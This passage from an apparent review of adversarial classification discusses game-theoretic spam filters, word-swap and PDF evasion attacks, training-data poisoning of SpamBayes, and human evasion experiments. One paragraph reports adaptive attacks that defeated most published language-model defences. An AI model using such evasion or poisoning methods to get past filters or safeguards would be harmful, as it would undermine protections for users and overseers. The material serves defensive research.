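On Ling-Spam, the adversary-aware filter faced exactly the simulated spammer it was designed for. The experiment shows that the program works and that its approximations do little harm. It also shows how much damage this spammer could do to a filter that ignored it. It provides no evidence that real spammers choose their words as this one does. The spam tests of adversarial risk analysis have the same weakness, although in those tests the simulated spammer's beliefs sometimes differed from the learner's guess.

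A simulated spammer may not write usable spam. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, give an example with a small classifier trained on one legitimate message and one spam message. The spam warned that the recipient's account had been compromised and offered a link to recover it. Rewording it to say that the account was in danger got it past the classifier, with a loss to the attacker of 0.869. A string of meaningless letters gave a loss of only 0.443. An attacker who only minimizes this loss would therefore send the meaningless letters, which can't deceive anyone, and a filter trained against her would learn to catch mail that real spammers don't send.

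They address this by requiring the altered message to stay close in meaning to the original. They turn each message into a list of numbers with BERT, a language model from Google, and compute the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. The reworded warning scored 0.992 and the meaningless string 0.735, so a minimum of 0.9 would allow the first and rule out the second. They report that the restriction improves results on average. However, somebody has to choose this minimum too. A provider could estimate it from spam messages that it has in both original and disguised form, but they note that the provider is unlikely to have the originals.

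### Old filters on newer mail

The second design does not require simulating a spammer. Brückner and Scheffer used it in 2009 with 65,000 public emails from 2000 to 2002 and 40,000 private ones from 2000 to 2007. They trained each filter on 200 messages from the oldest 6,000, tested it on all the later messages, and repeated this 50 times with different training samples. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random spam message gets a higher spam score than a random legitimate one.

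The filters based on games did significantly better than the ordinary support vector machine and logistic regression. A version in which the spammer's loss was the exact opposite of the learner's did slightly better than the Nash filter on the public mail and about equally well on the private mail. This result does not support the argument that treating spammers as pure enemies is too pessimistic. Brückner and Scheffer explain that the losses they used were opposed anyway, so the Nash filter had no advantage over that version.

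The next experiment gave the two sides different interests. The provider had to pay to store every message it did not delete, in proportion to the message's size, while the spammer cared only about the number of messages delivered. At almost any given share of legitimate mail delivered, the Nash filter now needed less storage than all the others, including ordinary filters that took storage costs into account. This comparison is fairer than most because the filters being compared do equal harm to legitimate mail. But the curves mostly cover filters that deliver between about 84% and 98% of legitimate mail, and no provider could accept losing even 2%.

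Two later papers used the four collections in the table above. In 2011 Brückner and Scheffer drew 400 training messages from the oldest 4,000 in each collection and repeated this 20 times. Brückner and colleagues used a similar procedure in 2012. Both papers divided the later mail in each collection into 20 consecutive batches, giving 80 batches for comparing any two filters. A filter won a batch if its F-measure was significantly higher than the other's at the 5% level.

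| Filters compared | Wins and losses, 2011 | Wins and losses, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash against ordinary logistic regression | 72 to 0 | 59 to 5 |
| Nash logistic regression against ordinary support vector machine | 72 to 0 | 57 to 8 |
| Stackelberg against Nash logistic regression | 16 to 14 | not tested |
| Ordinary support vector machine against ordinary logistic regression | 6 to 44 | 40 to 2 |

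(The Stackelberg filter here assumes a spammer with the logistic loss.)

The Nash filter clearly held up better over time than the ordinary filters. Choosing between Nash and Stackelberg made little difference, despite the theoretical arguments about who moves first. In the 2012 tests, a worst-case filter designed for a spammer who deletes up to 25 words from each message did worse than the ordinary support vector machine on 30 batches and better on 20, which fits the view that worst-case filters are too pessimistic.

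The game-based filters showed no clear gain on TREC 2007, which contains mail from 8 April to 6 July 2007 (Cormack and Lynam, *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*). Brückner and colleagues think the mail changed too little in those three months for a game to help. That explanation is plausible, but it would be equally true if the game-based filters were good at coping with any kind of change.

The counts are also weaker evidence than they seem. The 20 batches from one collection come from the same mailboxes, and the same trained filters classify all of them, so the 59 wins are far from independent. In effect there are four histories, and one of them lasts only three months. The last row of the table shows that the same two ordinary filters rank in the opposite order in the two papers, even though the collections are the same. The 2011 paper set the filters' parameters by cross-validation within the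 training sample, and the 2012 paper used a later batch of mail, which may explain the reversal. If so, a change in tuning can matter about as much as adding a game.

### What else could explain the gain

The senders of the newer mail changed their messages, and some surely did so to get past filters. But they were responding to the filters in use at the time, not to one that researchers trained years later on 400 old messages. A spammer who dropped a word in 2009 may have done so because a provider's filter blocked messages containing it or because she had switched to selling another product.

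The Nash filter relies less on particular words, so it loses less accuracy when any of them goes out of use. This may help it cope with both ordinary drift in mail and deliberate changes by spammers. The advantage is useful to a provider in either case. But if it comes from handling ordinary drift, a simpler method might provide the same protection, and the result is weak evidence of how the filter would perform once spammers started to respond to it.

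In their 2012 paper, Brückner and colleagues compared the Nash support vector machine, which uses a smoothed loss, with an ordinary filter that used the same loss but didn't model an attacker. The Nash version did better on 74 batches and worse on 2, so the smoothed loss doesn't explain the gain, and training on altered mail seems to help. They did not include a filter trained on mail with random alterations of the same size, which would show whether the equilibrium predicts the right alterations or whether almost any would work as well.

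A 2011 result suggests that the details of the game may matter less than the theory implies. The Stackelberg filter for a spammer with a linear loss beat ordinary logistic regression by 48 batches to 6. The version with a logistic loss beat logistic regression by 57 to 5 and the linear version by 23 to 10. But the linear version is closely related to the support vector machine with uneven margins, so a learner that simply required a wider margin for spam could have achieved most of the wins.

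Blocking spam more aggressively can also raise the F-measure, even if the filter is no better at telling spam from legitimate mail. If later spam gets lower scores than earlier spam, a more aggressive filter will catch more of it, but an ordinary filter with a lower threshold might do as well. The 2009 result is stronger on this point because the area under the ROC curve depends only on how the filter ranks messages, not on the threshold, so the gain must have come from better weights.

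The F-measure also changes with the share of mail that is spam. A filter that catches 95% of spam and wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate mail has an F-measure of 0.88 if a fifth of the mail is spam, 0.95 if half is, and 0.97 if nine tenths is. Fawcett described one mailbox in which spam varied between 32% and 90% of the daily mail within a month. Comparisons between filters on the same batch are still valid, but a change in a filter's score over time may only reflect a change in the share of spam. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* points out that a filter can get a high F-measure on mostly-spam mail by blocking everything. On the full TREC 2007 collection, which is two-thirds spam, such a filter would score 0.80.

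A more direct test would compare the model's forecast with what spammers did next. The Nash equilibrium predicts which words a spammer will add and delete, and the later mail shows which words became more or less common. Brückner and colleagues counted the predicted changes and found at most about one word added and one deleted per legitimate message. They did not report whether later spam showed the changes predicted for it.

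### A parameter that recent mail does not reveal

The Nash filter requires a value for ρ_A, the spammer's penalty for altering her mail. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it by training on messages from the oldest 2,000 and checking which value worked best on the next 2,000. They expected spammers to have changed their mail slightly between the two batches, enough to show which values were better.

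Changing ρ_A had almost no effect on the F-measure in the second batch but a much stronger one on mail from later years. The researchers concluded that ρ_A is difficult to estimate without labelled mail from the future or some other knowledge of the spammer. The learner's own parameter was easier to set. For the remaining tests they fixed ρ_A at 8 for logistic regression and 2 for the support vector machine, the values that generally did best on the second batch.

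The 59 wins show that a single rough value can work on several collections. But a provider whose spammers adapted faster or slower could not have told from its recent mail that the value was wrong. This also limits what we can learn about the game from this design, since a parameter that fits later mail could describe either how fast mail changes or how much spammers dislike rewriting it.

### Spam with the wrong date

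Tests on later mail also depend on correct dates. In 2009 Brückner and Scheffer avoided the public collections from TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST, because the spam in them had fabricated delivery dates. Cormack (2007) explains in *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* that the English collection combined legitimate mail from the web with about 22,000 spam messages from May 2006. The organisers altered each of those spam messages to look as if it had reached the same server at around the same time as some legitimate message. The collection has 24,912 spam messages, so nearly nine in ten carry a false date. TREC 2007 doesn't have this problem, because it consists of all the mail that one server received.

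The false dates weaken the year-by-year results in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, which combined the TREC collections from 2006 and 2007. Much of the spam dated before 2006 probably came from a single month, so a comparison between 1999 and 2004 may show changes in legitimate mail but hardly any in spam.

The same paper repeated the test on about 3.2 million real and fake reviews of phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014. Brückner and Scheffer's filter did better than the newer one from 2004 to 2006. From 2007 on, the newer filter matched or beat Brückner and Scheffer's with at least one of the tested amounts of generated data, and from 2012 to 2014 it did better with every amount. Its gain over ordinary logistic regression also appeared only in later years. This supports the claim that the newer method ages well, though for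 reviews rather than mail.

### Small samples and filters that never retrain

The filters in these tests were trained on very few messages, mostly 400, compared with about 8,000 for Paul Graham's filter. Brückner and colleagues also varied the number from 50 to 3,200 on the provider's mail and found that the advantage of the Nash filters shrank as the training set grew. They concluded that the benefit is greatest for small and medium samples. A large provider has millions of labelled messages, so the trend suggests that it would gain less, although nobody tested the filters at that scale.

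Training is also slow. One of the two algorithms took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training, because each step involves solving several optimisation problems. The other avoids this but often needs several thousand steps. The Stackelberg filter with the linear loss was the fastest of the game-based filters in 2011, which is another reason to prefer a simple wider margin.

The tests also froze each filter after training and then ran it on mail sent up to several years later. Filters in actual use keep learning, and the TREC evaluations were designed to test this. The filters took in messages in order of arrival and received the correct label for each one right after classifying it. In another version, they had to classify roughly 1,000 more messages before getting the label. NIST's *Proceedings* describe four forms of feedback for the 2007 evaluation.

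Ordinary filters did very well under these conditions. On the English collection from 2006, the best one gave a random legitimate message a higher spam score than a random spam message about once in 1,850 comparisons. With delayed labels, this happened about once in 600. The altered spam may explain some of this success, but the best filters also did well on two private collections of more recent mail. Cormack concluded that the new mail was no harder to filter than the previous year's and that "spammers have not defeated content-based filters".

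None of the three papers on prediction games compared its filters with an ordinary filter that kept retraining. Their results are therefore most relevant to someone who has a few hundred labelled messages and can't update the filter. A test with delayed labels, like those in TREC, could show whether anyone else would benefit. It would retrain both kinds of filter on the same schedule and gradually lengthen the delay to see when the Nash filter starts to outperform the ordinary one.

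## Tests with attacks the model did not foresee

Most of the tests on stored mail simulated a spammer with the costs and moves that the filter's designers assumed. Several research groups have instead given the attacker a move or aim that the designers left out, and measured how much of the protection remained.

### Swapping a word for its equivalent

A spammer can write "cash" if a filter penalises "money". Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues proposed such swaps in 2007 in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, and Dalvi and colleagues had already included synonyms in one of their tests. But most later models used some version of Lowd and Meek's cost function, which adds a cost for every word that differs from the spammer's ideal message. In 2014 Li and Vorobeychik, who had proved that attackers can copy learnable filters, showed in *Feature Cross-Substitution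 in Adversarial Classification* that this function overstates the cost of swaps.

If adding or deleting a word costs 1, replacing "money" with "cash" costs 2, and a spammer with a budget of 5 can make only two such swaps. Yet the advertisement sells about as well with either word. Li and Vorobeychik therefore grouped words into classes of equivalents, which could be synonyms or spellings a few letters apart, such as "clearance" and "claerance", and made swaps within a class free. The same spammer can then replace every suspicious word that has an equivalent and still have her whole budget of 5 for other changes.

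### Why dropping words can help the spammer

Filters usually ignore words that carry little information, because a filter with too many features starts to fit chance patterns in its training mail. If old spam often contained "money" and seldom "cash", a filter limited to a few hundred words would keep "money" and drop "cash". This barely reduces its accuracy while spammers stay the same. Once they switch to "cash", the message loses all the points it had for "money", and the filter has no score for "cash".

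Li and Vorobeychik tested this with four kinds of classifier on the Enron emails, Ling-Spam and a collection of internet advertisements. On Enron, they varied the number of words kept from 5 to 1,000, out of a pool of 3,000. They report that the best number of words to keep tended to be higher when there was an attack, and that evasion often caused several times as much error as ordinary sources.

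The second finding is better supported. In the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published with the paper, one referee wrote that most graphs seemed to show no shift in the best number of words. Li and Vorobeychik replied that many curves are flat near their lowest point, that they had picked the smallest number of words that reached that point, and that they did not claim the shift was universal. They also conceded that swaps of one or two letters made only a modest difference. Larger classes of equivalents made a bigger difference.

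### Putting the swaps into the game

Their simpler remedy replaces each class of words with one feature, which records whether the message contains any word in the class. The spammer then gains nothing by swapping one word for another in the same class. On the Enron mail, a filter built this way often did significantly better than both of Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg filters. It did poorly on Ling-Spam, where even an ordinary support vector machine had a fairly low error rate. This may be because classes based on spelling also group unrelated words, such as "sale" and "safe".

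The other remedy is a Stackelberg game with many attackers, one for each kind of spam in the training mail. The program starts with a few random attacks and finds the best filter against them. It works out each attacker's reply to that filter, adds the replies to the list of attacks, and repeats until no new replies appear. To save time, it sorts the spam into about 100 clusters and treats each as one attacker. Li and Vorobeychik allowed the attackers a total cost of 5 and five test messages in one setting, and 20 and ten in another. The resulting filter beat the ordinary and the Stackelberg filters on all three collections.

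That win is partly circular, since the winning filter was the only one built for these attackers. The more informative result is that filters prepared for Brückner and Scheffer's spammer, who makes fractional changes, were not well prepared for one who adds, deletes or swaps whole words.

The exact method can also handle only 10 to 30 features, according to *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016). A provider that wanted the optimal filter would have to discard nearly all the words its filter uses, which would help a spammer who swaps words.

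### Retraining on every attack found so far

Li and colleagues replaced the exact calculation with a loop that works with any learning algorithm:

1. Train a filter on the original mail.
2. For each spam message, search for the altered version that would serve the attacker best against this filter.
3. Add any altered versions that are new to the training mail, with the label "spam".
4. Retrain, and stop when step 2 finds nothing new.

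Unlike the learner in the simulation by Dalvi and colleagues, this loop keeps all old attacks, so it has to end if the number of possible messages is finite. In practice it took between 5 and 20 rounds.

When the loop stops, the training loss also gives a provider an upper limit on the damage from attacks. By then the training mail contains every attack on the final filter, so the training loss includes the damage from those attacks, plus the loss on earlier attacks and on the original spam. The limit applies to the training mail and assumes that the search in step 2 finds the attacker's best option. The search changes one feature at a time and can get stuck, so Li and colleagues ran it from several random starting points, after which it seldom missed the best attack.

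With 30 words, the retraining loop did nearly as well as the exact method. With 2,000, the retrained filters performed about equally well however little the attacker minded changing her messages, while ordinary filters did much worse against an attacker who hardly minded. Li and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy when nobody attacked, but they tested this on handwritten digits, whereas the Nash filters had lost accuracy on unattacked mail.

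Further tests gave the defender the wrong cost function. In one, the defender assumed that the attacker's cost grew exponentially with distance, when it actually grew with the square of the distance. In another, the attacker could swap equivalent words, while the defender still assumed the exponential cost. The retrained filters held up well in both. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) develops the exact method and the loop for features that are either present or absent, and also reports considerable robustness to several wrong models of the attacker.

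The swapping test can be reconciled with the 2014 result, despite their apparent contradiction, because a swap is a deletion plus an addition, and the assumed attacker could already make both. The defender had assumed too high a penalty for the combination but had not ruled it out. If a filter is trained against an attacker who changes many words, its training may well have included most of the useful swaps.

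### Attacks on files that have to work

A simulated attacker who edits a list of features can produce a list that no real message or file could have. For example, adding an object to a PDF makes the file larger, so a real attacker can't add one and shrink the file at the same time. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, measured how much this matters for detectors of malicious PDFs. The distance between the original and edited features is also a poor guide to whether a malicious file can still do harm. A malicious program still works after an attacker adds thousands of meaningless instructions, but deleting a single tag can break it.

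They tested two detectors based on how a document's parts connect, SL2013 and Hidost, and two versions of PDFRate, which uses the document's content and details such as its size and author. They retrained each one with the loop described above, once against simulated changes to feature values and once against EvadeML. This program inserts, deletes and swaps parts of real files, then runs each result in an isolated system to check that it still does harm. The table shows the share of 100 malicious files for which EvadeML found no version that got past the detector.

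| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on feature changes | Same, with some features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013, 6,087 structural features | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost, 961 structural features | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, 135 numerical features | 2% | 96% | 100% | not defined |
| PDFRate, same features as yes or no | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

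The feature-level model worked fully for the content-based detectors, but 30 to 38 of the 100 files could still get through the structural ones. In the last row, recording only whether each PDFRate feature was zero raised the detector's resistance from 2% to 100% without any model of an attacker, which is a reason for caution in crediting the game.

### What the attacker cannot change

In the last column of the table, the simulated attacker is also forbidden to change "conserved" features, which are those a real attacker can't change individually without disabling the attack. Tong and colleagues found 8 of these features in SL2013, 7 in Hidost and 4 in the yes-or-no version of PDFRate. The restriction raised SL2013's resistance from 62% to 87% and Hidost's from 70% to 100%. It also restored much of the accuracy on unattacked files that feature-level retraining had lost.

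Ordinary statistics would not have found these features. When Tong and colleagues trained a classifier to keep only its 8 most useful features, just 3 were conserved. Some of the best clues in old malware are details that lazy attackers left out, such as an author's name, and an attacker can quickly add those. Conserved features can be poor clues, because legitimate files need many of them too. A detector that checked only for JavaScript, the programming language many malicious PDFs use, flagged 4% of harmless files and missed 14% of malicious ones.

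Five further attacks reversed the ranking in the table. The detectors retrained on EvadeML mostly fell to 0% against an attack called MalGAN, while those retrained with conserved features stayed at 100%. MalGAN changes feature values, but only by adding features, which an attacker could do in a real file. Another attack disguised the names of the tags that count as conserved in PDFRate. A detector using only those features caught nothing, but the one that had used them to limit the simulated attacker still resisted the attack 98% of the time. The structural detectors did less well against an attack that hides malicious code inside harmless documents, and Tong and colleagues suggest that such detectors may be inherently difficult to harden.

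An abstract attacker with a few realistic limits thus prepared the detectors for more kinds of attack than one powerful real attack did. For spam, Tong and colleagues suggest that one such limit could be the presence of a link or an attachment. Requiring the attacker to keep these would exclude some impossible spam, but not the meaningless strings of letters that fooled the small classifier of Benfield and colleagues, unless the attacker also had to keep the sales pitch.

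### Spam sent for the filter to learn from

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the training mail was clean, and the 2018 paper by Li and Vorobeychik does not cover tampering with it. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had already dropped this assumption in 2008, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They attacked SpamBayes, a free filter that scores words much as Graham's did and sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure.

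The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. Recipients correctly mark them as spam, and the filter learns to treat those words as suspicious. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and "syllabus" appears in 2 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones. The word's spam score is then about 0.09. Adding 101 of the attacker's messages to the spam, all containing "syllabus", raises the score to about 0.83.

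Nelson and colleagues built the attacker's messages from 90,000 words common in online newsgroups. When these messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages, and the researchers judged it unusable. The 1% figure somewhat understates the size of the attack, because the messages were very long. At 2%, they contained over six times as many words as all the other training mail combined. A provider could notice that, or limit the length of the messages it trains on.

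Both the attacker's move and her aims are new. In earlier models, the spammer had no reason to want legitimate mail blocked. Here she may want the recipient to lose patience and switch the filter off, or she may be a contractor who wants a rival's bid to disappear. In a second experiment, the attacker targeted 20 messages individually. For each one, she guessed 30% of the words and sent 300 emails containing them. This changed the filter's classification of 12 of the 20 messages.

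The tests covered two defences. The first trains a small filter with and without each new message, and discards the message if including it causes too many errors. It caught every bulk attack message and discarded no ordinary spam, but it couldn't detect the attack on a single future message, because that attack doesn't harm the filtering of mail already in hand. The second defence adjusts the thresholds as the attack shifts messages' scores. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter labelled nearly all spam "unsure".

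This complicates Lowd and Meek's remedy of retraining, because fast retraining also gives a tamperer quicker access to the filter. Li and colleagues' loop doesn't add to this risk, because the provider generates the extra messages itself.

### Attackers who adapt to a published defence

An adaptive evaluation lets the attacker study the finished defence before choosing an attack. By 2020 this was the accepted standard for defences of neural networks. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. They found that no single strategy worked on all thirteen, and concluded that a tester has to tailor the attack to each defence. A loop like the one by Li and colleagues, which relies on one automatic search, can't replace such a test.

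In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) tested 12 published defences of language models against attackers who adapted to them. The attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

Evaluations from 2026 have applied this standard. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) re-tests published safeguards against an attacker who knows which one she faces, and notes that the original tests used whatever attacks existed at the time. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports a defence that stopped 94% of a fixed set of attacks, then tests it against attackers who adapt. The adaptive tests covered only 30 scenarios, and the same team built the defence and the test. A limit built into the system's design is more interesting because it doesn't depend on recognising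 an attack. No attacker, even one with inside knowledge, got the system to authorise an action.

### Which wrong assumption did the most damage

Nobody has varied the attacker's costs, her moves and the order of play on the same filter, so ranking the harm from wrong assumptions about each means judging across different experiments. Wrong costs did the least harm in these tests. The retrained filters still worked when the cost function had the wrong form, and even when swaps were free. But the tests don't show what happens when a provider badly underestimates how much spammers will change their messages. In the earlier example with ρ_A, that mistake let spam through.

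Wrong assumptions about what an attacker could do caused much more damage than wrong estimates of what spammers lose by disguising spam. The structural PDF detectors were hardened against changes that no working file could contain, and they missed about a third of the attacks that were possible. Detectors trained on one real attack often failed completely against a different one. Attackers could defeat SpamBayes by tampering with its training mail, without disguising any spam, so a better estimate of that loss would not have helped.

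Where designers tested against fixed attacks, the order of moves mattered as much as which moves the attacker had, as the language-model results show. The two effects are hard to separate, because attackers who adapt to a defense usually find new moves too. Stackelberg filters avoid the mistake of assuming a fixed attack, since they are designed for an attacker who responds to the filter, but they can still be wrong about which responses are available to the attacker.

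### A richer game or none

A game theorist can answer that these failures show the need for a better game. The theory gives a good filter against a specified attacker, and the specification was wrong. Li and Vorobeychik added swaps to it, Tong and colleagues added a handful of fixed features, and both got better classifiers. A defender who gives up on modelling still makes an assumption, because using an ordinary filter means assuming that spammers won't respond at all. EvadeML got past three of the four PDF detectors nearly every time when they had not been prepared for it.

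One objection is that this reply can be used to excuse any failure. Somebody has to discover a move before a modeller can add it, and by then a provider could train on examples of it. The PDF experiments are the best answer because they tested a prediction that could have failed. The richer model also helped against attacks that had played no part in building it, while training on examples of one attack did not.

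The richest game isn't necessarily the best one to use. The exact game with many attackers handled at most a few dozen features, and the yes-or-no version of PDFRate matched the best retrained detectors against EvadeML without using a game. The fixed features were much easier to add, since they only removed moves from the simulated attacker. A provider could try the same with mail by requiring every simulated spam message to keep a working link or some other way to reach the seller, but Tong and colleagues tested the idea only on PDF files.

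## Experiments with people who try to evade a filter

In the spam tests described so far, a program played the spammer and searched for her best reply. In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) had people play the spammer instead. They could not recruit enough real spammers, so they hired 265 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

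### Twenty tries at one message

In each task, participants saw one of ten spam or phishing emails next to an empty box, where they had to write a version that got past a filter but stayed close to the original. They had 20 submissions per task, the first five for practice. Each participant did at most two tasks, and the total was 482. After each submission, participants learned whether the filter had blocked it and, if not, how it scored. A blocked message scored zero, and a delivered one scored up to 100, with more points for staying closer to the original. The pay was $1 plus 4 cents for each point of the best score.

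The filter was a naive Bayes classifier that used 500 words and was about 91% accurate on ordinary test mail. Ke and colleagues randomly varied the filter's reliability and the scoring rule. In some tasks, the filter reversed each verdict with 10% probability. The score penalised every changed word in some tasks, but in others it didn't penalise swapping a word for a synonym or for a spelling that differed by one or two letters. Participants didn't know which words the filter used, whether it made random errors, or how the scoring worked.

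The table gives average scores, rescaled for each email so that 100 is the best submission anyone made and 10 is the worst.

| Filter | Every change counts | Swaps are free | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random errors | 24.0 | 30.1 | 26.9 |
| 10% random errors | 20.0 | 20.6 | 20.3 |

People found the task hard. The filter without random errors blocked 77% of their submissions, and the one with random errors blocked 82%.

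### How random errors misled people

The five-point difference understates the effect. Without errors, the filter would have blocked most submissions, so reversing its verdicts at random should have let more through. If participants had written equally good messages in both conditions, the filter with errors would have blocked only about 72%. It blocked 82%, which implies that it would have blocked about 90% of their messages without the errors. On these figures, half of the deliveries that participants saw resulted from errors.

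When the filter had reversed its verdict on one message, the odds that it blocked the next were more than 20 times as high, presumably because people kept building on a text that had got through by luck. Each reversal also raised the odds of a block by about half for the rest of the task.

The attacker in Lowd and Meek's theory would have submitted the same message several times and accepted the majority verdict. The participants had only 20 submissions and instead made about 46 word edits per submission.

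Ke and colleagues recommend adding a small amount of noise to filters but warn that it reduces accuracy. At the level they tested, errors on ordinary mail would rise from 9% to about 17%, which is far too high for a mail provider. A provider might give false answers only to accounts it suspects of testing the filter, but the experiment did not cover that.

### What people changed

In theory, the spammer disguises a message with as few changes as possible. The participants got better at evading the filter with practice, but there was little evidence that their delivered messages scored higher, as they would have if the participants had learned to make fewer changes.

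Participants also rarely used synonyms, the obvious swap, which made up less than 3% of all edits. Changes of one or two letters made up more than 45%. Some of those were whole-word swaps that happened to look like small edits, since many short words differ by only a letter or two, but over 22% of the two-letter changes produced a string that isn't in a dictionary. A filter hardened only against synonyms would have missed most of these edits.

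Failure made people try less hard. When a submission scored higher than the one before, they spent longer on the next one and did better. After two blocked submissions in a row, they spent less time, whereas a careful attacker would take more time to think.

Missing information, rather than poor reasoning, explains some of the gap between these people and the theory's attacker. The participants didn't know the cost function and had only 20 submissions, whereas Lowd and Meek's simulated attacker used thousands of queries. Ke and colleagues don't report the best possible score for each email, so the results don't show how far people fell short of it.

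The experiment supports the earlier warning about dropping words from a filter. Emails were harder to disguise when a larger share of their words were among the filter's 500. In the tasks with random errors, increasing this share by ten percentage points roughly doubled the odds of being blocked. But the share varied only among the ten emails, which also differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on random errors.

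### A simulated human spammer

Ke and colleagues then built a model of how people evade filters. For each of the filter's words, a support vector machine predicts whether a person will add or remove that word in the next submission. Its inputs are the last two submissions, their scores and verdicts, and the person's demographic details. A second set of models predicts whether the person will replace a deleted word.

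The predictions were over 97% accurate, but high accuracy is easy to reach because most of the 500 words don't change from one submission to the next. Ke and colleagues therefore ran the model starting from the original emails and compared its scores with people's. The model averaged 29.9 without random errors and 20.8 with them, close to people's averages of 26.9 and 20.3. It was less accurate about the effect of free swaps, predicting a gain of 3 points without random errors when people had gained 6.

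A provider could use such a model instead of a best response when it trains a filter. However, the model has a separate part for each word in this filter, so a filter with different words would need new parts and new data. The theory's attacker is much less realistic, but a program can compute her response to a filter that nobody has built yet.

### Pirates, doors and a defence that expected too much

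Experiments on security games have tested the choice of defence more directly. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, had engineering students choose one of eight doors while three pirates guarded doors at random. The students started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents per point. Before choosing, they saw 0, 5 or 20 guard placements, or the exact probability of a guard at each door. Forty students played each version.

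One defence, DOBSS, which Los Angeles airport was using at the time, assumes a perfectly rational attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour. Pita and colleagues' own defence, COBRA, protects against any choice within 2.5 points of the attacker's best. It also allows for people's tendency to assume, when they know little, that the guards are spread evenly.

In the first of four sets of payoffs, DOBSS should have earned the defender 0.39 points per game. When students knew the exact probabilities, only 5 of the 40 chose the predicted door or one equally good for the defender, and the defender lost 2.19 points on average. With the best version of COBRA, the defender lost 0.33. A worst-case defence, which could lose at most 1.63, would also have done better than DOBSS.

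The payoffs help explain the size of this difference. Pita and colleagues chose three of the four sets so that small mistakes by the attacker would hurt the defender, and made the first set the most dangerous. In the third set, where mistakes did less harm, DOBSS was significantly better than every other defence when students had full information. A COBRA setting that they later tried on 40 new students did slightly better, losing 1.35 points against 1.5 for DOBSS. The fourth set was zero-sum, so the attacker's mistakes could only help the defender, and guarding against them gained nothing when students were well informed.

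The same distinction matters for spam. A spammer who chooses a poor disguise is easier to catch with a filter that looks for disguised messages, but one who miscalculates can do real damage when the filter works by making spam unprofitable. In the small spam game, tightening the filter by 3 points cost the learner 3 and drove out a spammer whose prize was 5. If she adds the six words anyway, at a loss to herself, the learner's cost is 7, whereas leaving the filter alone would have cost it 4. Tightening is therefore worthwhile only if fewer than a quarter of such spammers make this mistake.

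### Do experts play better than volunteers?

None of the participants in these experiments were professional attackers. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) came closest in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, where they tested 27 current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. They compared these experts with Mechanical Turk workers in a similar game with eight targets and three guards. The full study had 547 participants, who played 11,102 games.

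Nguyen and colleagues' defence assumes quantal response, in which people's choices are noisy, but replaces the expected value of a target with a weighted sum of the chance of meeting a guard, the reward and the penalty. They estimated the weights from the choices of 33 people. Raising the chance of meeting a guard by ten percentage points deterred people as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points. The model's predictions fitted people's choices in 51% of 100 other games, compared with 8% for quantal response based on expected value.

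Against the experts, this defence beat DOBSS in all 22 games tested, 19 times significantly, even though its weights came from ordinary workers. Its advantage over MATCH, a defence that limits the harm from mistakes without predicting them, was smaller than it had been against the workers. It won 6 games significantly and lost 3, compared with 13 and 1 against the workers. Nguyen and colleagues had picked games in which the defences differed, so these counts overstate how often the choice of defence would matter.

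Nguyen and colleagues fitted the ordinary noisy-choice model to both groups and found the experts somewhat more rational, with a rationality parameter of 0.91 compared with 0.77 for the workers. When two targets differ by one point in expected value, these parameters imply that experts favour the better one by about 2.5 to 1 and workers by about 2.2 to 1.

Volunteers are therefore a better substitute for professionals than one might expect, at least in a short game that shows all the payoffs on the screen. But working spammers get far more feedback than either group did, and unsuccessful ones can quit. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises earlier models of attackers for ignoring how people adapt after their attacks succeed or fail. The email experiment allowed each person at most 40 submissions, so it could capture only the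 start of that adaptation.

### When people know the rule

People make mistakes even when they can see how a classifier weighs its inputs. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) showed 100 people the true weights of a classifier that predicts college admissions. Each person had ten hours to divide among two or four parts of an application, such as a résumé and a cover letter. Each hour spent on a part raised its score by 5 points at first, by 2.5 after four hours, and by 1 after eight.

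| What the classifier weighs | People who found the best plan |
|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | 21 of 27 |
| Four parts, similar weights | 14 of 25 |
| Two parts, unequal weights | 5 of 24 |
| Four parts, unequal weights | 1 of 24 |

With four unequal parts, the best plan put eight hours into the most important part and none into the least important. On average, people put about four hours too few into the most important part, and 18 of the 24 spent time on the least important. They had one attempt and no feedback, and were paid $16 an hour for a survey that took about five and a half minutes. A real spam filter weighs thousands of words, but a spammer can see which of her messages arrive.

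Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that such mistakes can either hurt or help the classifier's owner. The owner loses if many qualified people fall short of the threshold while unqualified people overshoot it. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) describe two ways a classifier built for rational people can fail. Its threshold may be raised to guard against changes that people never make, or it may be vulnerable to people who change more than they need to.

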